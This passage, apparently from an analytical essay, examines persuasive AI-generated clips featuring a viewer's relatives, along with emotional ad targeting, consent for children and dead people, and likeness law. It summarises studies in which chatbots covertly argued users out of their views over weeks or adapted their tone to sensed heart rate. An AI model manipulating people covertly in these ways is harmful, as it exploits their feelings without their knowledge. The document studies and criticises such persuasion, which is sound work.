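Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The top of the fraction is about 15.7. If d is 0.11, the size that Peer and colleagues estimated for trust in self-morphs, d² is 0.0121 and the study needs about 1,300 people per group.

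That estimate is for hidden traces of the viewer's own face, so it is only a benchmark for a small effect. A visible daughter could have a much larger one. If donations typically varied by £3 (one standard deviation), the requirements would be:

| Effect in standard deviations | Difference in average donation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 33p | about 1,300 |
| 0.20 | 60p | about 390 |
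| 0.30 | 90p | about 175 |
| 0.50 | £1.50 | about 63 |

A university could therefore find out fairly cheaply whether the effect is large. Testing whether a label changes the effect takes many more people, because the researchers have to compare two differences, the daughter's advantage with the label and her advantage without it. If her advantage were 0.11 without a label and zero with one, they would need about 2,600 fathers in each of the four groups, or 10,400 altogether. If the label only halved the advantage, they would need four times as many.

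Showing each father both his daughter and a stranger would require far fewer participants. If a man's two donations were moderately correlated (0.5), about 650 fathers would be enough to detect an effect of 0.11, ignoring labels. But he would probably guess the purpose of the study, and if he had refused his daughter, that might change how he responded to the stranger.

Detecting a rise in the click rate from 1% to 1.1% takes about 163,000 people per group, a modest audience for a large advertising platform. Such a rise would change the behaviour of only one viewer in a thousand, but the 1,000 extra clicks per million views would be enough to interest an advertiser. Peer and colleagues left open whether companies, which have more resources and stronger incentives than academics, could make this kind of covert influence work.

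Measuring only donations on the day would miss some of the possible harm. Researchers could contact both father and daughter a month later and ask whether he remembered her making the request herself, whether he regretted his decision and whether the clip had caused an argument. They could ask the same questions of the families whose daughters had appeared only in clips shown to strangers, since some fathers and daughters will have argued that month anyway.

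## What emotional targeting adds

Suppose an insurer wants to sell life insurance to a man who worries easily. It can suit the message to his traits by emphasizing security, and to his mood by sending it on the evening his daughter leaves for university. It can also choose which relative the message shows, picking his daughter over his brother because he answers her texts within a minute. With a generated relative, the insurer can do all three at once, because the same software can show the daughter, adapt her lines for an anxious father, and have the clip ready that night.

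Emotional targeting means choosing a message or its timing based on what the sender knows or infers about a viewer's feelings. A trait such as anxiety changes slowly, so a questionnaire or a few years of clicks can reveal it. A mood may last an hour, and the sender has to detect or guess it. The date may be enough for a guess, because most parents feel something in the week a child moves out.

The deployer chooses who sees the clip and when, so the model that generates it has little information about the targeting. A daughter's approval of the script also doesn't cover when her father sees the clip.

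### Fitting the words to the person

Most research on AI persuasion uses text, and findings differ on how much personal information helps. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models and rate their agreement with a statement before and after. Some models were given the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some had also been trained on data about age, party and other characteristics. Personalising the conversations in these ways added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than one. Telling a model to supply plenty of information added 2.29 points.

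*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. In the experiment, 820 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and sex, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81.7% higher than in a debate between two humans. If 30 in 100 people would move after debating a human, about 44 would move after debating GPT-4 with those facts.

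The two results conflict less than they appear to. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that had personal data with models that did not, whereas the 81.7% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with human debaters. Without the data, GPT-4 still did somewhat better than the human debaters, though chance could explain that difference. Part of the 81.7% may therefore come from GPT-4's skill in debate.

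Other work doesn't settle the matter. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalised the messages.

Charity appeals are closer to what a relative might be made to say. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, each with about 650 Americans, who saw six short posts from cancer charities and could give away a ten-cent bonus. Some posts matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some suited a different sort of person. The mismatched posts did worse in the first experiment, and matching helped in the second. A wrong guess about a family could do an advertiser far more harm, for example if an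 ad showed a mother the son who stopped speaking to her last year.

These researchers did not give the persuader any information about how the person felt that day or about anyone they loved. Their results are good evidence that a few demographic facts do not make AI irresistible, but weak evidence about how persuasive an image or video of someone's daughter would be when that person is feeling low.

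### Pictures and video

There is less research on personalised images. For a dataset called *PVP*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 28,454 pictures meant to encourage 596 kinds of behaviour, such as not smoking. Some came from an image model and others from a web search. The researchers then asked 2,521 Koreans to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly each picture motivated them, and to fill in questionnaires about their personality and values.

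Knowing a viewer's traits helped software predict how motivating that person would rate a picture. A company could use this to generate many pictures, have the software score them for one viewer and show only the highest-scoring one. The message also made a large difference to the ratings. Pictures urging drivers to slow down near pedestrians averaged 8.19, while pictures urging people to do squats averaged 1.70. These ratings record how motivated people said they felt, and the study did not check whether anyone did the squats.

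The best test of video is the Indian retailer's experiment with a generated spokesperson, whose scripts drew on each customer's purchase history (Kapoor and Kumar, 2025, *Frontiers*). The personalised videos raised click-through rates by 9.4 percentage points over personalised pictures and 6.5 points over a generic video, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025).

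Zaino gives these gains as percentages rather than percentage points, which makes them sound much smaller. If 20 in 100 customers clicked on a picture, a 9.4% rise would bring the number to about 22, while a rise of 9.4 percentage points would bring it to about 29. The gain was therefore substantial, although each customer saw only one advertisement and may not have bought anything after clicking.

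Kapoor and Kumar also roughly estimated that 100,000 personalised videos would cost $220,000 with AI and $12 million without it. At $2.20 a video, an insurer that earned $500 from each new policy would break even with one extra sale for every 227 videos.

### Changing a mood and reading one

In January 2012, Facebook tested whether it could change its users' emotions. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that for one week the company hid some of friends' emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Each time a feed loaded, each post of the chosen kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

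People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about one word in every thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. The experiment drew criticism because users had agreed only to Facebook's general data policy. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote that the company might not have followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

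An effect of one word in a thousand is poor support for the common view that the study proves platforms can control feelings. The study also doesn't show that they can't, since removing a few posts from a crowded feed is a much weaker intervention than showing someone a video of their own child in tears. Kramer and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone bought or gave anything.

Reading a mood and adapting to it is a different technique, and a small experiment suggests it might work better. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot that opposed their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer their state and adjust its tone. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adapting chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for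 persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% without it.

These differences are large, but the study's design doesn't show what caused them. When Wei and colleagues withheld the bodily data, they also removed the instruction to adapt. The adapting chatbot asked fewer questions and sounded more assertive, so it might have done just as well with someone else's bodily data. When participants learned about the sensing, the adapting chatbot's advantage in their ratings shrank to 0.33 points, though these conversations always came second and participants may have tired of arguing. There was no clear evidence that their opinions moved any less after the disclosure. A defender of the refusal view would predict the same of labels, but 24 participants are too few to establish it.

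A chatbot also needs an opportunity to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. The subject never came up for 40% of the people the chatbot was meant to influence. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their average shift was less than 0.06 standard deviations.

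This is strong evidence that covert persuasion through ordinary chats is hard. It is less reassuring about advertising, because a platform can insert the clip of a father's daughter into his feed at any time, without waiting for him to mention insurance.

### Teenagers at a low moment

The best-documented dispute over mood-based advertising began in 2017, when The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document. IAPP's *Leak reveals Facebook ad campaign targeting teens' emotional states* summarises the allegation that Facebook could tell when users as young as 14 felt "worthless", "insecure" or "a failure", and so find "moments when young people need a confidence boost".

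Facebook called the story misleading and said in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It acknowledged that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers, without the usual internal review, but said the data were anonymous and aggregated and nobody had used them to target ads.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy director who left Facebook in 2017, contradicted this under oath in April 2025. She told a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She said a girl who deleted a selfie might then see an advertisement for a beauty product. Senator Richard Blumenthal said a document she supplied showed the advertising division developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers.

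Meta described her memoir as a mix of old claims and false accusations, and pointed to its 2017 statement on the teenagers. A week after the hearing, Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that internal messages made that statement look misleading. In one exchange, a Facebook vice-president asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or mood. Its deputy privacy chief replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." In another, an employee mentioned young mothers and their emotional state as a research topic.

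Both sides agree that Facebook analysed young people's feelings for the benefit of marketers. They still dispute whether it ever timed an advertisement to a particular girl's low mood, and an executive's inability to rule that out is not evidence that it happened. Wynn-Williams's account can't cover anything Meta has built since she left.

The company's denial also doesn't rule out emotional targeting. Even if a platform gives advertisers no way to select sad teenagers, its software can still direct ads to them if it learns that people who have just deleted a photo click on beauty products more often. No employee would have to choose to target sadness, or even know that the software was doing it.

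### Advertisements chosen from conversations

People tell chatbots things they would not post publicly. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements people see in most regions. Thirty-six organisations had asked the FTC to suspend the plan. Meta (2025) gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for boots. The company promised not to use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership for this purpose.

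That list might protect a man who tells the chatbot he is depressed, since depression is a health matter, but it doesn't include loneliness, bereavement or a quarrel with a son. A woman who asks for help writing her mother's eulogy has revealed how she feels, whom she misses and roughly when the funeral is. Those details would be very useful to an advertiser planning a family appeal.

Relatives can also reveal one another's feelings. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) notes that the revised policy covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. A daughter who asks the AI how to cheer up her newly divorced father has given Meta information about his mood that he may never have shared himself.

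Meta's personal agent, Muse, may know more about families. Booth (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, reported that its internal instructions have it map users and their contacts, including people who don't use Muse. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) adds that the instructions call for hourly updates on relationships and personal history. It is unconfirmed whether Meta uses these profiles to choose ads. But they would show whether the father listens to his daughter or his brother, which is what an insurer would most like to know.

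### Families that don't exist

Advertisers already match generated families to the viewer, but the families are fictional. 404 Media's *The Future of Advertising Is AI Generated Ads* found that Ticketmaster was running Facebook ads with several invented families, each dressed for a different team. The reporter saw one in which a family in blue hats invited him to the World Series. He presumed the choice of ad depended on location, demographics and past behaviour.

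The result was crude and used no real person's likeness. The method would need little change to include one, because the software already picks a cast the viewer might identify with and puts it in a standard scene. Zuckerberg has told investors that advertisers will increasingly supply only a goal and a means of payment, and AI will make the advertisement and find the customers. If that system could also use family photographs, it might learn by trial and error that a certain man responds on Sunday nights to advertisements featuring his daughter.

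### What an average can hide

On one reading of this evidence, the fear of emotional targeting is exaggerated. Personal data added less than half a point in the largest study, eight weeks of covert argument changed almost no one's views, and Facebook's experiment changed one word in a thousand. People who warn about emotional targeting should have to explain why featuring a relative would have a much larger effect.

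The other reading is that averages hide the effects on the people most at risk. Suppose that one viewer in 100 has recently lost their mother, and that an appeal in a mother's likeness raises those viewers' donations by a full standard deviation but affects nobody else. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a study of the general public would need about 157,000 people per group, roughly the group size in Facebook's experiment, while a study of people who recently lost their mother would need about 16 per group.

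An advertiser that can identify viewers who respond unusually strongly to a clip can pay to reach only them. Results from randomly chosen audiences may therefore understate how persuasive the same clip could be when a platform targets it.

But the second reading is only a possibility so far, because nobody has shown that grieving or lonely people respond more strongly to generated relatives. Some might find them unbearable and close the app. This reading is also easy to abuse, since anyone can answer a disappointing result by saying that the effect must lie in some group the researchers overlooked. Its supporters should name the group beforehand. There is almost no evidence about children. Hackenburg, Kim, Velez and Wei and their colleagues all studied adults, and the published Facebook results are not broken down by age.

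The records that would decide between the two readings mostly belong to companies.

| Comparison | What it would reveal | Who has the records |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the same emotional appeal among bereaved, lonely or very young viewers and among everyone else, with chance deciding who sees it | Whether a small average hides a large effect on a few people | Advertising platforms |
| The ads people receive after signs of a low mood and at other times | Whether the software has learned to seek out such moments | Advertising platforms |
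| Cancellations and refunds after emotional appeals and after plain ones | Whether buyers come to regret their decision | Insurers, shops and charities |

Platforms run randomized tests of advertisements all the time, so the first comparison might require only a new analysis of old results. But the platform would have to label people as bereaved or lonely, which is what critics want to prevent. Grassley asked Meta for all its research on targeted advertising, including who the subjects were, but an independent researcher can't demand such records.

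Researchers could partly get around this by asking several thousand adult volunteers to record their mood on their phones a few times a day and share which advertisements they were shown. If beauty or insurance ads became more common in the hours after a low score, the platform's software would be responding to mood, even if the company didn't let advertisers target it. The volunteers could also report what they bought and whether they still wanted it a month later.

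## Who can agree for a child or for someone who has died

An adult daughter can refuse to let an insurer use her face, but someone else would have to decide for a six-year-old, who is too young to judge the request, or for a grandmother who has died. The decision usually falls to a close relative, who may also have requested the content or be its intended viewer.

### Why parents normally decide

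Parents make most decisions for young children because they usually know the child best, care most about what happens and live with the result. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) gives them the main responsibility for bringing up a child and makes the child's best interests "their basic concern". It also ties their guidance to the child's "evolving capacities", so parents should have less say over a fifteen-year-old than over a toddler.

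Parental consent works best when the parent has no separate reason to want one answer. A father who consents to his son's operation gains only his son's better health, but he may want a generated clip of his son for himself. If the smoker's daughter is six, he is the requester, the viewer and the guardian, so he can give every permission the consent view requires. He may still decide well, but people with a stake in a decision often have to hand it to someone else, as when a trustee wants to buy a house from the trust.

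Parents with more to gain from sharing content about their children may be less careful about asking for consent. In *Sharenting Research*, O'Leary and Marechal (2026) surveyed about 2,000 parents in Ireland and France for the two countries' data protection authorities. Among those who shared content about their children online, 14% in Ireland and 10% in France considered themselves parent influencers, meaning they had a large following and might earn money from family content. These parents were particularly inconsistent about seeking their children's consent. They also posted more often than other parents, so habit could be as much the reason as money.

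### What the Convention promises a child

Article 16 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy and from unlawful attacks on their reputation. Article 3 makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" when courts, legislatures, authorities and welfare institutions make decisions about children. Other people's interests can therefore count too, although in adoption the child's interests are "the paramount consideration". Under Article 12, children who can form their own views may express them on anything that affects them, and governments must ensure that those views are given weight according to the child's age and maturity, but the article does not give children the right to decide.

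The Convention binds governments, not mothers or advertising platforms. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021), which explains how governments should apply the Convention online, is more directly relevant. It lists parents' sharing of photographs among the possible threats to a child's privacy. If a company needs consent to process a child's data, the committee says it should be freely given by the child or, depending on the child's age and capacity, by a parent. Companies that rely on a parent's consent should have to verify that it is informed and really comes from the parent, and children should be able to withdraw it.

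These checks don't address a parent's own interest in the outcome. A company could confirm that a woman is a girl's mother and understands the terms without learning that she wants to use the girl's face to get money from a grandparent.

### A child's face for a grandparent

Suppose this mother wants her father to help with the deposit on a house, so she generates a clip of her six-year-old daughter telling him how much she would love a garden.

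If the mother had filmed her real daughter, the girl would have known about the request. She might have refused or gone off script, and her grandfather might have noticed that the words weren't hers. The generated clip removes these checks. The mother could still say that she is acting in her daughter's interests, because the girl would enjoy the garden and parents already coach children to ask grandparents for things. But on his next visit, the grandfather may mention the garden to a child who doesn't know what he means, or quietly resent her for something she never said.

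The boy who wanted his grandfather to hear him in Punjabi is in a better position, because he chose the message and his parents only had to check the translation. A sensible rule for such clips would require that the idea for the appeal come from the child and that the child watch the result before anyone sends it. A mother could still meet this rule by coaching her daughter, but the girl would at least know what her grandfather was about to hear.

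### A child's face for the child's own parent

A riding school wants to show a father an ad with a generated image of his nine-year-old daughter on a pony, and he has ticked a box that allows it. He is free to accept advertising for himself, but it is much less clear that he can agree to the use of her face, because he is both the parent who should decide and the person the school wants to influence. The school could even include a preview of her on the pony when it asks for his permission.

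The best argument for letting a father approve an advertisement for riding lessons that features his daughter is that nobody else needs to see it. He already looks at pictures of her every day, her reputation doesn't suffer, and she may get the lessons. This is fairly convincing for a single picture on his phone, but less so if a platform keeps her face on file and tests which of her expressions makes him spend the most.

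The platform might also use what it knows about the girl, such as her age and her love of ponies. The UN committee wants governments to ban the profiling of children for commercial purposes. A system that chooses the pony because of what it has learned about her is profiling her, even though the target here is an adult and the committee was probably thinking of advertisements aimed at children.

A company could reduce the conflict of interest by asking the parent who won't see the advertisement. But many parents live alone with their children, including 10% of the Irish parents and 18% of the French parents in O'Leary and Marechal's sample. And a second parent who shares the household budget isn't fully independent. The riding school can show the father some other child on a pony, so it would be simpler to keep children out of advertisements aimed at their own parents.

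### When the parents disagree

Separated parents may each have authority over a child and each want something from the other. For example, a father might send his former wife a generated clip of their eight-year-old son asking to spend the whole summer at his father's house. She could object both as the boy's guardian and as the viewer.

A French law on children's image rights, *Loi no 2024-120 du 19 février 2024* (Journal officiel, 2024), covers part of this problem. It requires parents to jointly protect their child's image rights and to involve the child according to age and maturity. If the parents disagree, a judge can forbid one parent from distributing anything about the child without the other's permission. If the parents' distribution of the child's image seriously harms the child's dignity or moral integrity, a family member or whoever has taken the child in can ask a judge to transfer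 the exercise of the image right to them. A grandfather who received a degrading clip could therefore apply.

French courts have held in several rulings that publishing a child's photograph is a non-routine act that requires both parents' consent, according to *Sharing photos and videos of your child on social networks* (2025), guidance from CNIL, the French data protection authority.

But the law is poorly suited to generated appeals. The Sénat's *Garantir le respect du droit à l'image des enfants* (2023) explains that it was meant to address pictures that parents post themselves, sometimes to gain followers. The new powers apply to distributing a child's image and do not mention generating one. A court would have to decide whether sending a clip to one person counts as distribution, and the boy's mother would already have watched the clip before the court ruled.

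A clip like this also undermines the boy's right to be heard. Under Article 12, a child should have the opportunity to speak, directly or through a representative, in court proceedings that affect them. If the dispute over the summer reaches a judge, somebody should ask the boy what he wants, but his father has already used the clip to answer for him.

A service that learns of an objection from either parent should therefore stop the clip without trying to work out who is right. Some parents will object out of spite, but this does little harm, because the father can still make his case in his own words and the boy can phone his mother.

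### What children think of their parents' posts

The closest research on children's own opinions is about real pictures. For *Parents' and Children's Preferences about Parents Sharing about Children on Social Media*, Moser, Chen and Schoenebeck surveyed 331 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 10 to 17. Parents and children gave similar accounts of how often the parents posted, and both thought the parents shared about the right amount of information.

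Children and parents disagreed slightly about how often parents should ask permission. On a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (all of the time), the children's average was 2.80 and the parents' was 2.57. The parents rated how often they actually asked at 2.13. (One table in the paper swaps the first two figures, but the text and a second table support this order.) The gap may understate the children's feelings, since parents passed the survey on to them and some may have answered with a parent nearby.

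Children were happy for parents to post about their achievements and enjoyable family moments. They disliked embarrassing or unflattering pictures, posts about them getting into trouble and, as one child put it, "what they are really like at home". A clip of a girl crying and begging her father to stop smoking is much closer to what they disliked.

Many parents share material about their children without asking them. About 40% of parents in the Irish and French survey never or rarely sought their children's permission, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Sharenting Research* (2026), even though AI and deepfakes ranked second among the risks parents named. Amon, Kartvelishvili and colleagues found that most American parents who were active on social media felt comfortable sharing photos without their child's permission.

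Children don't always object to what their parents share about them. Docter-Loeb (2026), in *Are parents sharing too much online?*, cites a European survey in which the share of children who had asked their parents to remove something ranged from 3% in Lithuania to 29% in Romania. Researchers told Docter-Loeb that family dynamics can make it difficult to refuse, so a low figure doesn't prove that children are content. In OsloMet's *Sharenting in Norway*, children said they wanted parents to ask permission from an early age, explain what they would share and with whom, and respect a refusal.

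### When a child's refusal should be final

Neither the Convention nor the French law sets an age at which a child's opinion about their own image becomes decisive. Other laws set ages for agreeing to some online services, but refusing requires much less understanding than agreeing. A girl would need to understand who will see her and why before she could agree to appear in an advertisement, but she can refuse knowing only that she doesn't want her grandfather to watch a simulated version of her asking for money.

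Parents rightly override some refusals, such as a five-year-old's refusal of a vaccination, because giving in could harm her. She loses almost nothing if she never sees a persuasive clip, so her refusal should be final as soon as she can understand a simple explanation of the clip and say no to it. Many children could probably do this at five or six.

That age is a judgement rather than a research finding. Moser and colleagues found no difference between children aged 10 to 12, 13 to 14 and 15 to 17 in how often they thought parents should ask. This is a reason not to wait until the teenage years, but the survey included nobody under ten. Docter-Loeb describes a European project in which focus groups are planned with children aged 5 to 14, which could help fill that gap.

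Parents who say their five-year-old refuses everything can ask again another day, as long as they don't keep asking until the child gives in. A harder problem is that the parent who wants the clip is usually the one who reports the child's answer. A service could ask the child directly on the screen, but the parent might be sitting beside the child and influence the answer.

CNIL believes that older children should be able to exercise their data rights on social networks themselves. It cites a 2018 case in which a sixteen-year-old complained about his mother's posts and a court in Rome ordered her to stop or pay a fine.

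A child's agreement should count for less than a child's refusal. A ten-year-old who says yes to her father may just want to please him, so a service should also ask a parent who has nothing to gain, if there is one.

Toddlers can't meaningfully agree to the use of their image, and they may object later, as the grown-up Ella does in Deutsche Telekom's film. A parent could reasonably approve a clip of a two-year-old inviting her grandmother to a birthday party, but a clip of her asking for money is harder to justify. The service should delete either clip if she asks when she is older.

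### A grandmother who starts advertising

People can leave instructions about what happens to their likeness after they die, but most of those who are already dead never had a reason to. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, use a fictional case to show what might follow. Bianca is 35, and her grandmother Laura died seven years ago. She no longer grieves but still misses Laura, so she tries MaNana, an app that simulates dead grandmothers. She can't afford the €50 monthly subscription, so she uses the free version, which occasionally puts advertisements in its spoken and written messages.

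Bianca uploads her grandmother Laura's texts and voice messages, and the app reproduces Laura's accent and even her typing mistakes. One evening, after the free trial of the premium version ends, Bianca calls the simulation while making carbonara from Laura's recipe, and it advises her to order a portion from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels that she has disrespected her grandmother's memory. The app lets her delete her account but not the simulation.

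Similar products already exist. Dazed describes 2wai, an app for making avatars that will outlive the loved ones they depict, and its viral advertisement, in which a grandson talks to an avatar of his dead grandmother. But the advertisement uses the grandmother to promote the app itself, which is different from having her recommend another company's dinners to her own grandson.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska argue that Laura's dignity is at stake even if Bianca was right to think she wouldn't have minded being simulated. They acknowledge that critics find dignity too vague to be useful. Put more simply, the objection to the simulation is that a company used Laura's voice to tell her granddaughter not to bother with a recipe Laura had given her.

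Their safeguards include asking whoever uploads the data whether the dead person ever said how they wanted to be remembered. They also say services should explain the risks beforehand, admit only adults, and retire simulations respectfully on request or after long disuse. Both the person simulated and the people who will use the simulation should agree to it, a principle they call mutual consent. Simulations should stay off social media and send no notifications outside their own platform.

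Most of these safeguards would not have stopped the carbonara advertisement. Bianca is an adult, she called the simulation herself, and she accepted advertisements when she chose the free version. Questions about Laura's wishes might have made Bianca hesitate, but nobody would have checked her answers. Only a strict requirement for Laura's own consent would have stopped the advertisement. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska don't think a ban on simulating relatives is feasible, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. Hollanek still considered the industry largely unregulated in November 2025 (Polskie Radio, 2025).

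The difficulty of verifying consent is a good reason not to ban private memorials, since a son may correctly believe that his mother would have liked one. But it is a poor reason to allow advertising, because a company can stop selling advertisements in dead people's voices without verifying anything. It could make an exception for customers who approved such use while alive.

Another scenario shows why the dead person's agreement isn't enough. Henry, who is dying, secretly makes a simulation of himself for his adult children and prepays for twenty years. After the funeral, his son Simon ignores the invitation and gets a barrage of reminders, including emails written by the simulation. His daughter Rebecca finds the simulation comforting at first and then exhausting, but the company refuses to switch it off because its contract was with Henry. A woman who receives a hospice appeal in her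 late mother's likeness might not want it either, even if her mother had approved every word.

### A statement in Christopher Pelkey's voice

In November 2021, Gabriel Paul Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage attack. At the sentencing in an Arizona court on 1 May 2025, Pelkey's family made a real appeal of this kind by playing the judge a generated video of him. His sister, Stacey Wales, had struggled to write her own statement but kept hearing what her brother would say, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025).

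The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Wales wrote the script and that the video used an image of her brother's face and an imitation of his voice. The generated Pelkey told Horcasitas that in another life they "probably could have been friends" and, according to CBS News, that he believed in forgiveness.

Judge Todd Lang responded, "I love that AI." The ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that he found the video genuine and said Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He imposed a sentence a year longer than prosecutors had sought. The defence lawyer, Jason Lamm, called the video "inauthentic" (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism*).

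The longer sentence doesn't show that the video made the judge harsher, since the video's message was forgiveness. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, reports that the judge also had written statements from nearly 50 people to consider, and that 10 people spoke in court.

The judge's remarks are more revealing, because he knew the video was generated yet attributed the forgiveness in it to Pelkey. Wales may well have been right about her brother. But if she had said "I think he would have forgiven you", the judge would have been weighing a sister's opinion, whereas the video presented that opinion as her brother's own statement. One judge's reaction can't establish how viewers in general respond to a label, but it shows that someone can know a video is artificial and still treat its words as the depicted person's.

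Neither Pelkey nor the fictional Laura agreed to be simulated. Most people would probably still find Laura's case worse, because Wales had nothing to sell and was trying to express her brother's beliefs, while the delivery service didn't care about Laura's. But more was at stake in Pelkey's case. A wrong guess about Laura might cost Bianca the price of a takeaway, while a wrong guess about Pelkey could have affected how long a man spent in prison.

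Services also need a default for people who leave no instructions. Surveys about being simulated after death could help to set one, but they should ask separately about private memorials, family appeals, charities and advertising, and about who may write the simulated person's words. A woman who would love her great-grandchildren to hear her stories may hate the idea of being used to sell them food. For advertising, silence should count as a refusal, because a company that wants permission can ask its customers while they are alive.

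### Relatives who can no longer decide

A parent with dementia may need somebody else to decide for her but, unlike Laura, she can still be upset by the result. Suppose a son wants a clip of his mother asking his sister to pay half of the care-home fees. He manages their mother's money and will inherit more if his sister pays, so he has as strong an interest in the decision as the mother who wanted a house deposit.

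His mother's wishes before her illness should count most, especially if she recorded them or told someone other than him. A remark that she would "do anything for the family" isn't specific enough. She may also still be able to make part of the decision. Even if she can't follow an explanation of generated video, she may make clear that she doesn't want to appear in one, and her refusal should be final, as a young child's would be. If she does want to talk to her daughter about money, her son can help her phone her.

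## What the law already forbids

Most of the laws that could apply to persuasive content featuring a viewer's relatives were written for other purposes. Likeness laws grew largely out of disputes between performers and advertisers, Europe's ban on manipulative AI covers only significant harm, and China's rules on virtual relatives concern companion apps. The same clip of a boy could face quite different rules depending on whether a toy shop, a political campaign or his mother requested it.

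### What a claimant in California has to prove

California's right of publicity statute, *Civil Code section 3344* (Public.Law), prohibits knowingly using another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness to advertise or sell something without that person's prior consent. If the person is a minor, a parent or legal guardian must consent.

Lucy Koh, a federal judge who heard a case about ordinary people's faces in advertisements, listed what a claimant must prove. According to Koh's *Fraley v. Facebook, Inc* (2011), a claim under section 3344 has six elements:

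1. The defendant used the claimant's identity.
2. The use was to the defendant's advantage.
3. The claimant had not consented.
4. The claimant suffered an injury.
5. The defendant used the identity knowingly.
6. The use was directly connected with a commercial purpose.

The first four also make up an older claim that California's judges developed without a statute. For that claim, the defendant's advantage doesn't have to be commercial.

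Suppose a father uploads family photos to a shopping service on his television. A week later, the service shows him an ad in which his nine-year-old daughter and his adult brother wear coats from a shop that paid for the placement. Anyone who knows them can recognise them, the shop hopes to gain from the ad, and the service chose their faces deliberately. The remaining questions are whether they consented, who the audience is, and what injury they suffered, if any.

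The brother hasn't consented. Section 3344 requires his own agreement and does not allow a relative to give it for him. Nor does it expressly excuse a company that took the uploader's word. The daughter's father, however, can consent for her. The section does not require both parents to agree, and it does not exclude a parent who is the target of the ad, so he can permit a shop to use his daughter to sell to him. He might argue, though, that he had agreed only to a family screensaver.

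An ad that only one household sees can still be commercial use, because Section 3344 covers use "in any manner" for advertising or selling and sets no minimum audience. Paid sponsorship alone is not enough, however. A court must decide, as a question of fact, whether the person's likeness was directly connected with the sponsorship. The connection is close if an ad shows a girl wearing the coat on sale, and weaker if she appears only in a family slideshow that an insurer sponsored.

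The brother's injury is probably small. If he won, he would receive $750 or his actual losses, whichever was greater, plus any profits from the use of his face. Trying a hundred versions of him might not cost the service much more, because in Miller v. Collectors Universe (2008), a California appeals court allowed only one $750 award to a man whose name a company had put on thousands of certificates. The losing side also pays the winner's legal fees, so suing would be a large risk for a small sum. The brother may care more about stopping the ad. If a court orders its removal, the company normally has two business days to comply.

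Liability also depends on who made the ad. The section protects the owners of advertising media, including cable television systems, unless they knew the use was unauthorised. A service that only ran the shop's finished ad could rely on this protection, but one that picked the brother's photo and generated the scene would find that much harder.

The father has no claim of his own under section 3344, because the ad was meant to persuade him but did not use his face.

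### Friends as endorsers in Fraley v. Facebook

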